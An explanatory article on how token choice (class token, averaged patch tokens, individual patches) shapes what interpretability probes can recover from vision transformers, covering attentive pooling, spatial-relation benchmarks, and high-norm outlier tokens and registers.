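# How spatial and positional structure shapes what interpretability can find in vision transformers

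## What a vision transformer keeps for each part of an image

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design by applying the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, to image patches with as few changes as possible. Many current systems start from such a network, including the multimodal models, image generators, and video understanding and robotics systems mentioned in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025).

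Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying the numbers inside it. In a ViT, most of those numbers form vectors (lists of numbers), with one for each patch and one or more that belong to no patch. Researchers have to choose which vectors to read, and their choice affects what they find. Reading the vector in a patch's slot also involves an easily missed assumption that the vector describes that patch.

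### From pixels to 197 vectors

The model ViT-B/16 (B for the "Base" size, 16 for the side of a patch in pixels) divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14, or 196, patches. In general, an image of H by W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. Each patch in ViT-B/16 holds 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token. This vector also has 768 entries, but the match is a coincidence, since ViT-Large uses 1,024. Each layer changes the token's contents but not its slot in the grid, and the term "patch token" refers to the vector in that slot at any layer.

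So far, the vector doesn't depend on the patch's position in the image. To encode position, the original ViT adds a second learned vector for each slot at the input (an absolute position encoding). Some newer models, including DINOv3, instead rotate certain vectors inside every attention layer (a rotary encoding).

The model then adds one more vector to the front of the sequence, the class token, often written [CLS], which brings the total to 197 tokens. The class token doesn't come from any part of the image. Its starting value is learned during training and is the same for every image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes its role as aggregating information from the entire sequence. Some models also add a few other vectors without image content, known as registers.

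### What a layer does to a token

ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, and each has two steps. First, attention moves information between tokens. Then a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768.

For attention, learned linear maps turn each token into three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted sum of all the value vectors:

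yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√64) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√64)

The fraction is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights for token i add up to 1. Suppose the score qᵢ·kⱼ/√64 is 5 for one token and 0 for the other 196. The first token then gets a weight of 148/(148 + 196) = 0.43, and each of the others gets about 0.003. Attention can therefore concentrate on one token, but every other token still gets some weight. Twelve attention heads run this computation in parallel, each with its own linear maps, and a final linear map combines their outputs (12 × 64 = 768) into one update per token.

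The model adds the output of attention to each token's existing vector, then adds the output of the MLP to that sum. This is called a residual connection, or skip connection, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After 12 layers, a patch token is its starting vector plus 24 updates. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, trained ViTs without the skip connections in one chosen layer. Performance fell by 4 percent when that layer was in the middle of the network, and the vectors before it bore very little resemblance to the vectors after it.

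Before each step the model also applies layer norm to a copy of the token: it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts every coordinate by learned amounts. A token's norm, as distinct from layer norm, is the length of its vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has norm 5. Layer norm removes most differences in length before attention uses the token, so a token with ten times the usual norm doesn't send out values ten times as large. But an update of ordinary size changes that token's direction far less than an ordinary token's. Researchers mostly use the norm as a warning sign, since Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that a small share of patch tokens, the outlier tokens, have norms around ten times the rest.

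The same weights process the class token and the patch tokens, but the resulting vectors are not interchangeable. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, compared the directions of the two kinds of vector over 1,000 images. Attention made them more similar, and the layer norm before attention reduced their similarity again, to near zero or below. A method that works on one kind may well need checking before anyone applies it to the other.

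### One vector for the whole image

A classifier needs a single vector per image. In a ViT, this can be the final state of the class token or a pooled feature, usually the plain average of the 196 final patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first got very poor results from averaging, but traced the whole difference to the learning rate. With a suitable rate for each, the two methods classified about equally well. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists later designs that use each method. The reason it gives for preferring averaging is that the result does not depend on where in the grid a vector sits.

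Averaging the tokens makes interpretability harder because it hides whether a feature is strong in one patch or weak in all of them. Suppose one direction in the 768-dimensional space stands for a watermark, and the token over the watermark has strength 10 along it while the other 195 tokens have strength 0. The average strength is 10/196, or about 0.05. The average would be the same if every token had that strength.

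Real tokens also vary for unrelated reasons. If each token has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, the watermark's signal in its own token is ten standard deviations. Averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/√196, or 0.07, and the watermark's signal to 0.05, so the signal is now smaller than the noise.

Averaging also discards the layout of the 196 final vectors, because rearranging them among the slots gives exactly the same average. Rearranging the patches of the photograph, however, would change the final vectors themselves, because the model adds position before the first layer. Some information about layout can survive averaging if a token holds a combined feature such as "watermark at lower right", since that combination has its own direction and averaging only weakens it.

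The class token can weight patches unequally. With the attention weight of 0.43 from the earlier example and a value map that passes the feature on unchanged, it would receive the watermark at strength 4.3, compared with 0.05 under equal weights. Whether it receives the watermark this strongly depends on training, and it still has only one vector of 768 numbers for the whole picture.

### Where information sits and where it came from

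It is tempting to read the patch tokens as 196 separate descriptions, one per square. At the input that is correct. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, show why it need not stay correct, using a simplified layer without MLP or layer norm. The new vector for patch i is

hᵢ + cᵢ h_CLS + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ hⱼ

where cᵢ is the attention weight on the class token and the aᵢⱼ are the weights on the patches. The patch's own earlier vector is only one of the terms. Content can cross the whole image in a single layer, and in two layers it can also travel by way of the class token. Trained models do use such long routes: Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads that spread their attention over most of the image already in the lowest layers.

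Every piece of information in a patch token therefore has both a source place, the pixels it came from, and a storage place, the grid position of the token that holds it. A watermark in the lower right corner could leave its trace in a token over plain sky at the upper left. A spatial map of that trace would then highlight the sky, with no sign that the information came from elsewhere. Reading tokens finds only the storage place. To find the source place, researchers have to change the pixels and see which tokens respond, or trace the computation backwards. For this reason, *SAP-ViT* (2026), a classifier for medical images, uses a separate module to map final patch tokens back to input patches.

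This worry was raised about language models before it was applied to vision. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that pictures of attention "between words" show attention between mixtures of words. They also found that in BERT, the language model they studied, a word's own contribution to its vector shrank with depth but usually stayed larger than any other word's.

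For images, the evidence is mixed on whether a patch's final-layer token still represents that patch. Raghu and colleagues compared each final-layer token with every patch of the input, using a similarity score computed over many images. In ViTs with a class token, tokens from the interior of the grid were most similar to their own patch, while tokens at the border also resembled other border patches. The match was much weaker in a ViT trained to classify from the average of its tokens. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that features corresponded to the matching parts of the image through most of the network, but not at the end. They applied a ViT-B/16's class-token classifier, with no further training, to single patch tokens from the last layer. It picked the right ImageNet class 75.75 percent of the time on average across patches, compared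 with 84.20 percent for the class token. Many patches show only background, so their tokens must have held content from elsewhere in the image.

These results are partly compatible, because a vector can resemble its own patch more than any other patch and still contain information about the class of the whole image. But Raghu and colleagues also trained classifiers on single patch tokens from the top layers of a class-token ViT, and those classifiers did poorly. They used a different model and only ten training images per class, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. It is therefore prudent to check, for each model and layer, whether the information stored in a token came from that token's own patch.

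### Tools for reading the vectors

Researchers train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression, on a network's vectors without changing the network's weights. Darcet and colleagues, for example, trained one to predict a patch's grid position from its token. If a probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the vector's entries can recover the information, but the network may not use it.

An attention map shows one token's weights Aᵢⱼ for the 196 patches, laid out on the patch grid. The token is most often the class token in the last layer. Caron and colleagues popularized these maps by showing that in their model DINO, the maps follow the outlines of objects even though the model was trained without labels. The weights belong to tokens, so the map shows which storage places the chosen token draws on.

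A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a vector x as a constant vector b plus a weighted sum of a few directions dₖ from a large learned dictionary: x ≈ b + Σₖ fₖ dₖ, where nearly all the strengths fₖ are zero. Researchers try to name each feature by looking at the images or patches where it is strong. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) separates work on SAEs trained on CLIP's single image vector from work on SAEs trained on patch tokens, and only the patch-token SAEs give a spatial map for each feature.

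Ablation means switching off a token, feature, neuron or attention head and measuring what changes. Ghiasi and colleagues kept the class token out of the first 11 layers of their ViT-B/16 and inserted it as a constant vector at layer 12. Accuracy fell only from 84.20 to 78.61 percent, so the last layer of that model can gather most of the summary by itself. Ablation can test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, but the network can also fail for unrelated reasons when ablation puts it in a state that did not occur in training.

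### The model families

The information a token holds depends on what the model was trained to use it for. Marouani and colleagues group models by which tokens the loss (the error score that training reduces) acts on.

| Family | Training task | Tokens under the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Label-supervised ViT, DeiT-III | Predict the image's label; DeiT-III is a later, simple recipe for this | Usually the class token |
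| CLIP, OpenCLIP | Match images with their captions; OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP | Class token |
| MAE (masked autoencoder) | Rebuild the pixels of hidden patches | Patch tokens |
| DINO | Without labels, match the output of a slowly updated copy of the model across different crops of one image | Class token |
| DINOv2 | DINO's task, plus matching the copy's patch tokens at hidden patches | Both |
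| DINOv3 | DINOv2's approach at up to 7 billion parameters, plus a term that protects patch tokens in long training | Both |

The extra patch loss in *DINOv2* (2023) matters because it directly trains the patch tokens that leave the last layer. When the loss acts on the class token alone, nothing uses those final patch tokens, so no error signal corrects them. They are by-products of weights tuned for the class token. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own result, in which the last layer pools information for the class token and, because it processes all tokens the same way, does so for the patches as well.

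*Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes models with image-level training, such as CLIP, as encoding mainly global information. An extra training stage, using less than 1 percent of the compute originally used to train CLIP, made it easier to predict a patch's contents from its token. The fact that so little extra training was enough suggests that much of the local information was already in the network, in a form that was harder to read.

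## How much can be read from patch tokens, pooled features and the class token

Researchers can compare what different tokens hold by freezing a model and training separate probes on its class token, the average of its patch tokens, and the individual patch tokens. Because the model stays the same, a difference in accuracy must come from the choice of vectors or from the probes.

The average of the patch tokens can't contain any information that the tokens themselves lack, so an ideal probe with unlimited training data would never do worse on the tokens than on their average. Experiments can only measure how much harder averaging makes it to recover information. In the image tests below, the gap in accuracy between patch tokens and their average ranges from less than one percentage point to about forty. The class token could in principle hold information that the final patch tokens have lost,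 because the last layer computes it from the previous layer's tokens.

### Attentive pooling

If w holds a linear probe's weights for one answer and hᵢ is the token of patch i, the probe's score for that answer on the average token is

w · (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ = (1/N) Σᵢ w·hᵢ

This is the average of the scores that the same weights would give to each patch alone, so a patch of empty sky counts as much as a patch that shows the object. Attentive pooling replaces the equal weights with learned ones:

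1. The probe has a learned query vector q, and each patch gets the score q·hᵢ.
2. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ).
3. The probe forms the weighted sum z = Σᵢ aᵢ W hᵢ, where W is a learned linear map that some versions leave out.
4. A linear classifier takes z as its input.

If a truck covers 8 of 196 patches, and the query scores those patches 5 and the rest 0, the truck's patches get 86 percent of the weight, compared with 4 percent under plain averaging. A query of all zeros would give the plain average.

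The class token gathers information in the model's last layer much as the probe does, but the model learned the class token's query for its original task, while the probe learns its query for the task under test. A probe can also have several queries, each with its own weights and its own part of z, so it can represent two objects separately.

### Relations between objects

Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *SpaRRTa*, tested a task on which plain averaging should do badly. They used a game engine to render realistic scenes containing a human figure and two objects, such as a truck and a tree. The probe had to determine whether the truck was left of, right of, in front of or behind the tree, as seen from the camera in the easier version and from the human figure in the harder one. They excluded scenes in which the truck lay within 15 degrees of the border between two directions. They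 built five settings, from a desert to a city, and trained separate probes for three combinations of objects in each.

The table gives the percent accuracy on the final patch tokens of six of the 13 models, averaged over the five settings. Guessing among four equally common answers would give 25 percent. VGGT starts from the weights of DINOv2 and then trains on 3D tasks such as estimating depth and camera position.

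| Model | Camera view: average | Camera view: one query | Camera view: four queries | Human view: average | Human view: one query | Human view: four queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Base | 60.5 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
| MAE-Base | 59.9 | 84.9 | 92.6 | 42.6 | 64.5 | 70.7 |
| DeiT-III-Base | 52.4 | 59.2 | 77.5 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 56.9 |
| CLIP-Base | 41.3 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 37.0 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
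| DINOv2-Large with registers | 69.7 | 86.5 | 95.2 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 74.9 |
| VGGT-Large | 56.0 | 87.9 | 96.2 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 76.7 |

For DINOv2-Base, a single learned query adds 28 points in the camera view. The proposed explanation is that only the patches on the relevant objects are informative and the background dilutes them. The results for individual settings fit this: with plain averaging, accuracy falls from 66.7 percent in the bridge scene to 53.2 percent in the more cluttered city, but with four queries it falls only from 93.8 to 93.0 percent. The objects also differ between the two settings, so clutter may not be the only cause.

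The choice of tokens can also reverse a comparison between models. VGGT is worse at spatial relations than DINOv2-Large when judged by its average token, but slightly better in both views with four queries. The average token alone could therefore suggest, misleadingly, that 3D training had removed spatial information. Kargin and colleagues tested the class token only for these two models, and DINOv2 did better on that too. They also found that in VGGT's later layers, the class token's attention shifts from the objects to the registers, while patches on one object attend more to the other objects. This would explain why the class token became less useful for the task, but they did not test the explanation by changing the attention.

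### Recognising one main object

The gap is much smaller when the task is to name the main object in a photograph. *Attention, Please!* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared linear and attentive probes on ImageNet for models from several families. The linear probe read the class token, or the average token for models without a suitable class token, while the attentive probe used 32 queries on the patch tokens. The attentive probe added 0.5 points for DINO (77.3 to 77.8 percent), 0.8 for DINOv2-Base and 1.1 for CLIP-Large. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain for the larger DINOv2-g, from 86.5 percent with a linear probe to 87.2 percent with an attentive one.

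Models trained only to predict or restore parts of the image gained far more. MAE-Base rose from 67.7 to 75.6 percent, the image generator DiT from 32.7 to 57.0, and SimMIM, which like MAE reconstructs hidden patches, from 51.5 to 65.1. Psomas and colleagues point out that the gain is largest where training optimised the patch tokens rather than a summary. The training task can't be the whole explanation, since MAE's gain shrinks from 17.2 points in the small version to 3.3 in the large one, even though both train on the same task.

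For a photograph with one dominant object, the class token of a model like DINOv2 or CLIP loses almost nothing, provided the token was trained with its own loss. How much it loses probably also depends on how fine the distinctions are. On a set of 100 aircraft types, where the distinguishing details may be small, an attentive probe in the same study scored 61.2 percent and a linear probe 41.7 percent. Across the models that Kargin and colleagues tested, accuracy on aircraft types and flower species had almost no correlation with accuracy on spatial relations. Accuracy in the human view did correlate with depth estimation (R² = 0.43).

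Raghu and colleagues found in 2021 that how a model pools tokens during training affects what single patch tokens hold. Their classifiers on single patch tokens did poorly in a class-token ViT but well in the higher layers of a ViT trained to classify from the average token. A loss on the average reaches every patch directly, so it can push class information into all of them. Single patches can also hold class information without such a loss, since the best patch position in Ghiasi and colleagues' class-token ViT reached 80.16 percent accuracy.

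### Several sounds at once

None of these image studies tested pictures with many labelled objects, but audio research offers a close parallel. A spectrogram is a picture of a recording, with time along one axis and frequency along the other, so a transformer can cut it into patches like a photograph. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) probed six frozen audio transformers on recordings in which several sounds can occur together.

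Their own probe learns a set of prototype vectors, compares each with every patch token and keeps only the best match for each prototype. A linear classifier then combines these matches. A faint sound in a single patch can therefore count fully, however many other patches contain something else. This probe beat a linear probe on the class token by an average of 14.4 points of mean average precision across the six models and five datasets. Mean average precision is high when sounds present in a recording rank above absent ones.

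The authors also tested clips with one label each, which helps to separate two possible causes. For the model EAT, the scores were as follows (mean average precision for several sounds, accuracy for one):

| Readout | Several sounds (AudioSet subset) | One sound (ESC-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on class token | 17.3 | 75.3 |
| Attentive pooling with several heads | 26.1 | 89.8 |
| Prototypes | 31.7 | 86.8 |

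The class token performs worst in both columns, so it had lost information even about single sounds. Attentive pooling, which also produces a single vector, performs best when there is one sound but worse than the prototypes when there are several. One well-chosen weighted sum seems to be enough for one source, but several sources have to share the vector's limited capacity.

Patch tokens did not always give better results than the class token. For BEATs, another of the six models, the class token scored 24.7 on the AudioSet subset, compared with 21.9 for attentive pooling and 31.5 for the prototypes. After extra training with AudioSet labels, class-token probes ranked higher on similar recordings but stayed at the bottom on recordings of animal sounds.

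Small objects in photographs are the visual counterpart of faint sounds. Averaging the patch tokens should lose much of the information about these objects because they occupy few patches, but none of these studies varied an object's size while keeping everything else fixed.

### Predicting brain activity

*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared how well four choices of tokens from DINOv2-Base and CLIP-Base predict brain activity. Ten people looked at photographs while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). The researchers predicted the signal at 17 electrodes towards the back of the head, fitting the prediction on 16,540 images and testing it on another 200. The table shows the peak correlation between predicted and measured signals, using tokens from all 12 layers together.

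| Tokens | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.477 | 0.476 |
| Average of patches | 0.505 | 0.478 |
| Class token and average | 0.500 | 0.485 |
| Class token and every patch | 0.656 | 0.640 |

Adding the class token to the average changes the result by less than 0.01, so nearly all of the gain in the last row must come from keeping the patches separate. The same is true when the prediction uses only the best layer.

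Every choice of tokens was compressed to 3,000 components before fitting, so the regression always had the same number of inputs. This is only a partial control, because the components are still computed from very different amounts of data. In one layer of this CLIP model, the class token supplies 768 numbers, while the class token and the 49 patch tokens together supply 38,400.

Joining the patches in a fixed order also preserves the layout of the image, so the regression can link an edge at the lower left to a particular response. Layout probably explains much of the gap. The best single layer was the second of 12, and the correlation peaked less than 120 milliseconds after the image appeared and was strongest at electrodes over the visual cortex. These results suggest that the correlation reflects simple visual features and their positions more than the identity of objects. AlexNet, a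 convolutional network from 2012 whose early layers keep the layout, did slightly better than either transformer, at 0.677. Baghel and colleagues don't report a run with raw pixels or an untrained transformer, which would show how much of the correlation depends on what the models learned.

### Which layer to probe

Most of these comparisons use the last layer, which is often not the best one. Kargin and colleagues repeated their test with four queries on each layer of DINOv2-Large and VGGT, which both have 24. Accuracy rose through the early layers, levelled off and peaked at layers 18 and 20, then fell slightly towards the end. Bolya and colleagues argue more broadly that a network's best visual features are in its intermediate layers, not at its output. Kargin and colleagues suggest that the last layers represent mainly abstract content, such as "dog" regardless of where the dog is, and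 discard precise geometry. That is plausible, but the curves would look the same if the geometry were still there in a form that the probe handles less well.

The apparent best layer also depends on the probe. Psomas and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on several layers of MAE-Base, which has 12, and measured accuracy on ImageNet:

| Layer | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45.8 | 69.6 |
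| 9 | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| 10 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| 12 | 67.7 | 75.6 |

In MAE, the attentive probe recovers most of the information about an object's class by layer 6 and gains almost nothing after layer 9. The linear probe recovers much of this information only in the second half of the network. This suggests that the later layers mainly put the information into a form that a linear probe can use without choosing patches.

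### Whether the gain comes from a larger probe

An attentive probe can compute more than a linear probe on averaged tokens, so part of its advantage may come from the probe and not from the tokens. The usual check is to count trainable parameters. In SpaRRTa, the linear probe for the Base models has 4,612 parameters and the probe with one query has 5,381. The extra 769 parameters are one query vector and one offset, yet they account for most of the improvement for DINOv2-Base and MAE-Base. For DeiT-III, one query adds only 7 points in the camera view, and the much larger probe with four queries (77,380 parameters) adds another 18. The result with one query therefore doesn't rule out probe capacity as the main reason for DeiT-III's gain.

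Psomas and colleagues provide the most thorough check of how parameter count affects probe accuracy. For MAE-Base on ImageNet, a linear probe on the average token scored 66.7 percent, and one query with 769 extra parameters raised this to 71.7 percent. Replacing the query with a deeper scoring network added almost 1.2 million parameters but only about one more percentage point. They also built an attentive probe with roughly a quarter of the parameters of the linear probe on the class token, and it still scored higher, at 70.3 percent compared with 67.7 percent.

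Rauch and colleagues also tried a more powerful probe on the class token. A small nonlinear network on EAT's class token scored 20.6 on the AudioSet subset, up from 17.3 for the linear probe but far below the 31.7 of the prototypes. They also tried a linear classifier on all patch tokens joined end to end, which has hundreds of times more inputs than the class token. It ranked near the bottom overall. This suggests that the prototypes' gain does not come from more inputs and parameters alone, though a probe that large may have overfitted.

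Parameter counts still don't fully capture what a probe can compute. The weights in attentive pooling depend on the tokens, so the probe is nonlinear and can do part of the task itself. Suppose the tokens on the truck encode "truck, far left" and the tokens on the tree encode "tree, centre". One query can pick out the truck and another the tree, and the classifier can then compare their positions. The probe would give the right answer even if no token in the model encoded the relation "truck left of tree". The attention maps in SpaRRTa are compatible with this, since different queries often attend to different objects.

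A fair control would train the same probe, with the same images and tuning, on the patch tokens of an untrained network with the same architecture. This would show how well the probe can score when the patches carry little more than colour, texture and position. Kargin and colleagues report no such run, but their comparison across models is a partial substitute. With the same four-query design, CLIP reaches 63.5 percent in the camera view and DINOv2-Base reaches 93.2 percent, so the probe cannot score highly on just any set of tokens.

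They also checked whether the probes had merely learned particular objects, since the training and test images shared the same objects and scenery. They took a probe trained on scenes with a camel, a cactus and a person, and adapted it to scenes with a camel, a barrel and a different person. With 25 images of the new combination, the probe on DINOv2-Large reached 82.0 percent in the camera view, while a new probe needed 500 images to reach 82.4 percent. Much of what the first probe had learned therefore applied to other objects.

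### Decodable information and used information

These experiments show that information can be decoded, but not whether the model uses it. The difference is clearest in a classifier whose output depends only on the final class token, because the final patch tokens can't affect the classification, whatever a probe recovers from them. The same information may still have affected the output in an earlier layer, where the class token could attend to the patches. Ablating it in the patch tokens of a middle layer would test that.

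A probe can also fail when the information is present. A linear probe on VGGT's average token scored 44 percent in the human view, while four queries on the same patch tokens scored 77 percent. The patch tokens contained the information, but averaging them made it harder for a linear probe to read.

A gain from patch tokens also doesn't show that the probe reads the tokens over the object. An attentive probe can put its weight anywhere on the grid, including on outlier tokens in the background, which hold information about the whole image according to probes of single tokens. Psomas and colleagues tested where their probe's accuracy came from by making one query at a time weight all patches equally. Accuracy fell most when they did this to queries whose weight had been concentrated on the labelled object, so the probe relied on those patches.

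## What outlier patch tokens contain

The outlier tokens first drew attention because LOST, a method for finding objects, worked poorly with DINOv2. LOST uses the features of a frozen ViT to locate the main object in a photograph without labels. On one standard set of photographs, it found the object in 61.9 percent of images with DINO but only 35.3 percent with DINOv2, a later and otherwise stronger model.

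In the 40-layer DINOv2-Giant, Darcet and colleagues found that most output patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, while a small second group had much higher norms. Because a simple cutoff could separate the two groups, the researchers classified every token with a norm above 150 as an outlier. These outliers made up 2.37 percent of all patch tokens. DINO-Base had no such high-norm group.

The outliers in DINOv2-Giant became distinct from other patch tokens around layer 15 and appeared only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 models, only the three largest had outliers.

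Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before attention could mix in content from elsewhere. Patches that later became outliers were unusually similar to their neighbours, as patches of sky or wall would be. Outliers were also more common near the image border, where photographs tend to show background.

Image content was only one influence on where outliers appeared. In the official DINOv2 model, outliers added up over many images formed vertical stripes, and at some grid positions more than 20 percent of tokens were outliers. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the training code, which shrank the 16 by 16 map of position vectors to 7 by 7 without smoothing it first. Adding smoothing removed the stripes.

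### Three probes

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on the output tokens of DINOv2-Giant to find out what the outliers contained. One probe predicted each token's position on the grid and was right for 41.7 percent of ordinary tokens and 22.8 percent of outliers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.79 grid cells for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for outliers. If those averages count correct predictions as zero, the wrong predictions were off by an average of about 1.4 cells for ordinary tokens and 6.6 for outliers.

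Another probe reconstructed the pixels of the token's own patch, with an error of 18.4 for ordinary tokens and 25.2 for outliers. Outliers tend to appear in plain background, which should be easier to reconstruct than a detailed object because a single colour describes it well. Their higher error is therefore stronger evidence that they hold less information about their own patch than it would be if both groups covered equally detailed patches.

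For the last test, they picked one patch token at random from each image, either an ordinary one or an outlier, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. The table gives the percent accuracy on seven of the 14 datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft types | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
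| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 37.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| Places205 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

A token over a patch of sky can thus be used to identify the type of aircraft four times out of five, although the pixels in that patch contain almost no evidence of the type. Repeating the aircraft test with other random tokens changed the accuracy by only about half a point. On Caltech-101, the outlier token even gave slightly better accuracy than the class token.

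The pattern is weaker on ImageNet and Places205, where an outlier token scored only two or three points higher than an ordinary one and well below the class token. Ordinary tokens clearly also hold a good deal of information about the whole image, so outliers differ from them only in degree.

### Why this looked like storage

The probes suggested that an outlier token holds less information about its own patch and more about the whole image than other patch tokens do, and that outliers occur where the patch adds little to its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to "store, process and retrieve global information". In the terms used earlier, the outlier's grid position is the storage place, while the source place is mostly elsewhere in the image. The hypothesis led them to add register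 tokens during training, and the outliers then disappeared from the patches.

The evidence that outlier tokens gain global information is stronger than the evidence that they lose local information. In the classification test, the outlier probe was trained on outliers. For position and pixels, Darcet and colleagues describe one probe per task, shared by all patch tokens. About 98 percent of those tokens are ordinary, so the probe mostly learns how ordinary tokens encode position. It could fail on outliers, whose vectors are ten times as long, even if they still encode position in a different way. A separate probe trained only on outliers would show how much local information is gone.

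A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the stored information. There are some signs that attention passes on less from these tokens than their norms suggest. In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues found that the outliers stood out clearly in the last layer's queries and keys, but not in the values that attention passes on.

The content stored in outlier tokens may even matter less than their large activations. In the last attention layer of a DINOv2-Large trained with four registers, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) replaced the registers' contribution to the other tokens with that of a single constructed token. The resulting updates had a cosine similarity of 0.834 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction). The paper concludes that the main role of registers may be to hold large activations. If outliers play the same role, much of what a probe finds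 in them could be incidental.

A link between a token's norm and its content does not show that one causes the other. Writing global information into a token might raise its norm, or some third process might cause both. Researchers have to intervene in the network to distinguish these possibilities, as Ma and colleagues did when they lowered the outliers' norms by limiting how much patches attend to the class token.

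### Which findings hold in other models

Most of this evidence came from one model, DINOv2-Giant. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the probes on that model and five others, defining outliers as the 2 percent of tokens with the highest norms in each model. The table shows position accuracy (percent), pixel error and ImageNet accuracy (percent). Pixel errors are best compared within a row, because patch sizes differ between models.

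| Model | Position: ordinary | Position: outlier | Pixels: ordinary | Pixels: outlier | ImageNet: ordinary | ImageNet: outlier | ImageNet: class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Giant | 45.5 | 7.6 | 337 | 926 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 6.8 | 8.2 | 573 | 984 | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 7.5 | 7.1 | 801 | 1,506 | 69.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2-Small | 28.1 | 19.2 | 383 | 522 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 74.8 |
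| Swin-Small | 19.4 | 13.4 | 3,945 | 3,687 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 3,826 | 5,132 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 80.9 |

(Swin and PVT have no class token, so the last column gives the average of their patch tokens.)

The results for DINOv2-Giant replicate, with a sharper contrast than in the original. On ImageNet, outliers beat ordinary tokens by 18 points instead of three, mainly because ordinary tokens did worse. One possible reason is that this classifier was trained on 200,000 images, while the full ImageNet training set has about 1.2 million. With more examples, a probe may learn to extract the less accessible class information in ordinary tokens.

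In OpenCLIP-Base and DeiT-III-Medium, as in DINOv2-Giant, outliers hold more information about the whole image and less about their own pixels, and their patches resemble neighbouring patches. The evidence that outliers lose position information is much weaker. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-Base as supporting the original claim, but the probe finds the exact position more often for its outliers than for its ordinary tokens. The probe's guesses for outliers are still further off on average, at 6.38 cells compared with 3.87 for ordinary tokens. Always guessing the centre of the image would give 5.35. A probe could produce this combination by assigning most outliers to a few positions near the border, where it is sometimes exactly right and otherwise far off. In DeiT-III-Medium, outliers have lower accuracy but a smaller average distance. A clear loss of position information has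 therefore been shown only for DINOv2-Giant.

DINOv2-Small has no separate group of high-norm tokens, so it serves as a control. On ImageNet classification, its top 2 percent of tokens by norm score only 1.4 points higher than the rest, as one would expect if real outliers are the tokens that store global information. But they score nine points lower on predicting position and have a higher pixel error. Higher-norm tokens can evidently do worse on these two tests of local information even in a model without outliers, so classification is the most diagnostic of the three tests.

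### Smaller models

Within the DINOv2 family, only large models have outliers, but in other families smaller models have them too. Darcet and colleagues saw them in the Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that OpenCLIP-Base, with fewer than 300 million parameters, has considerably higher norms than the much larger OpenCLIP-Huge. Size alone therefore can't explain outliers, and the training method must matter as well.

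DeiT-III-Small is the smallest model in which several groups report outlier tokens. Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, found high-norm tokens in this model. Adding registers only partly reduced them and improved performance modestly. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) also reports many artifact patches in the model and suggests its long training as a plausible cause. In the version trained on ImageNet-1k, the artifacts moved to other parts of the image when the model ran at 4-bit precision, so the storage location for a given image can depend on numerical precision.

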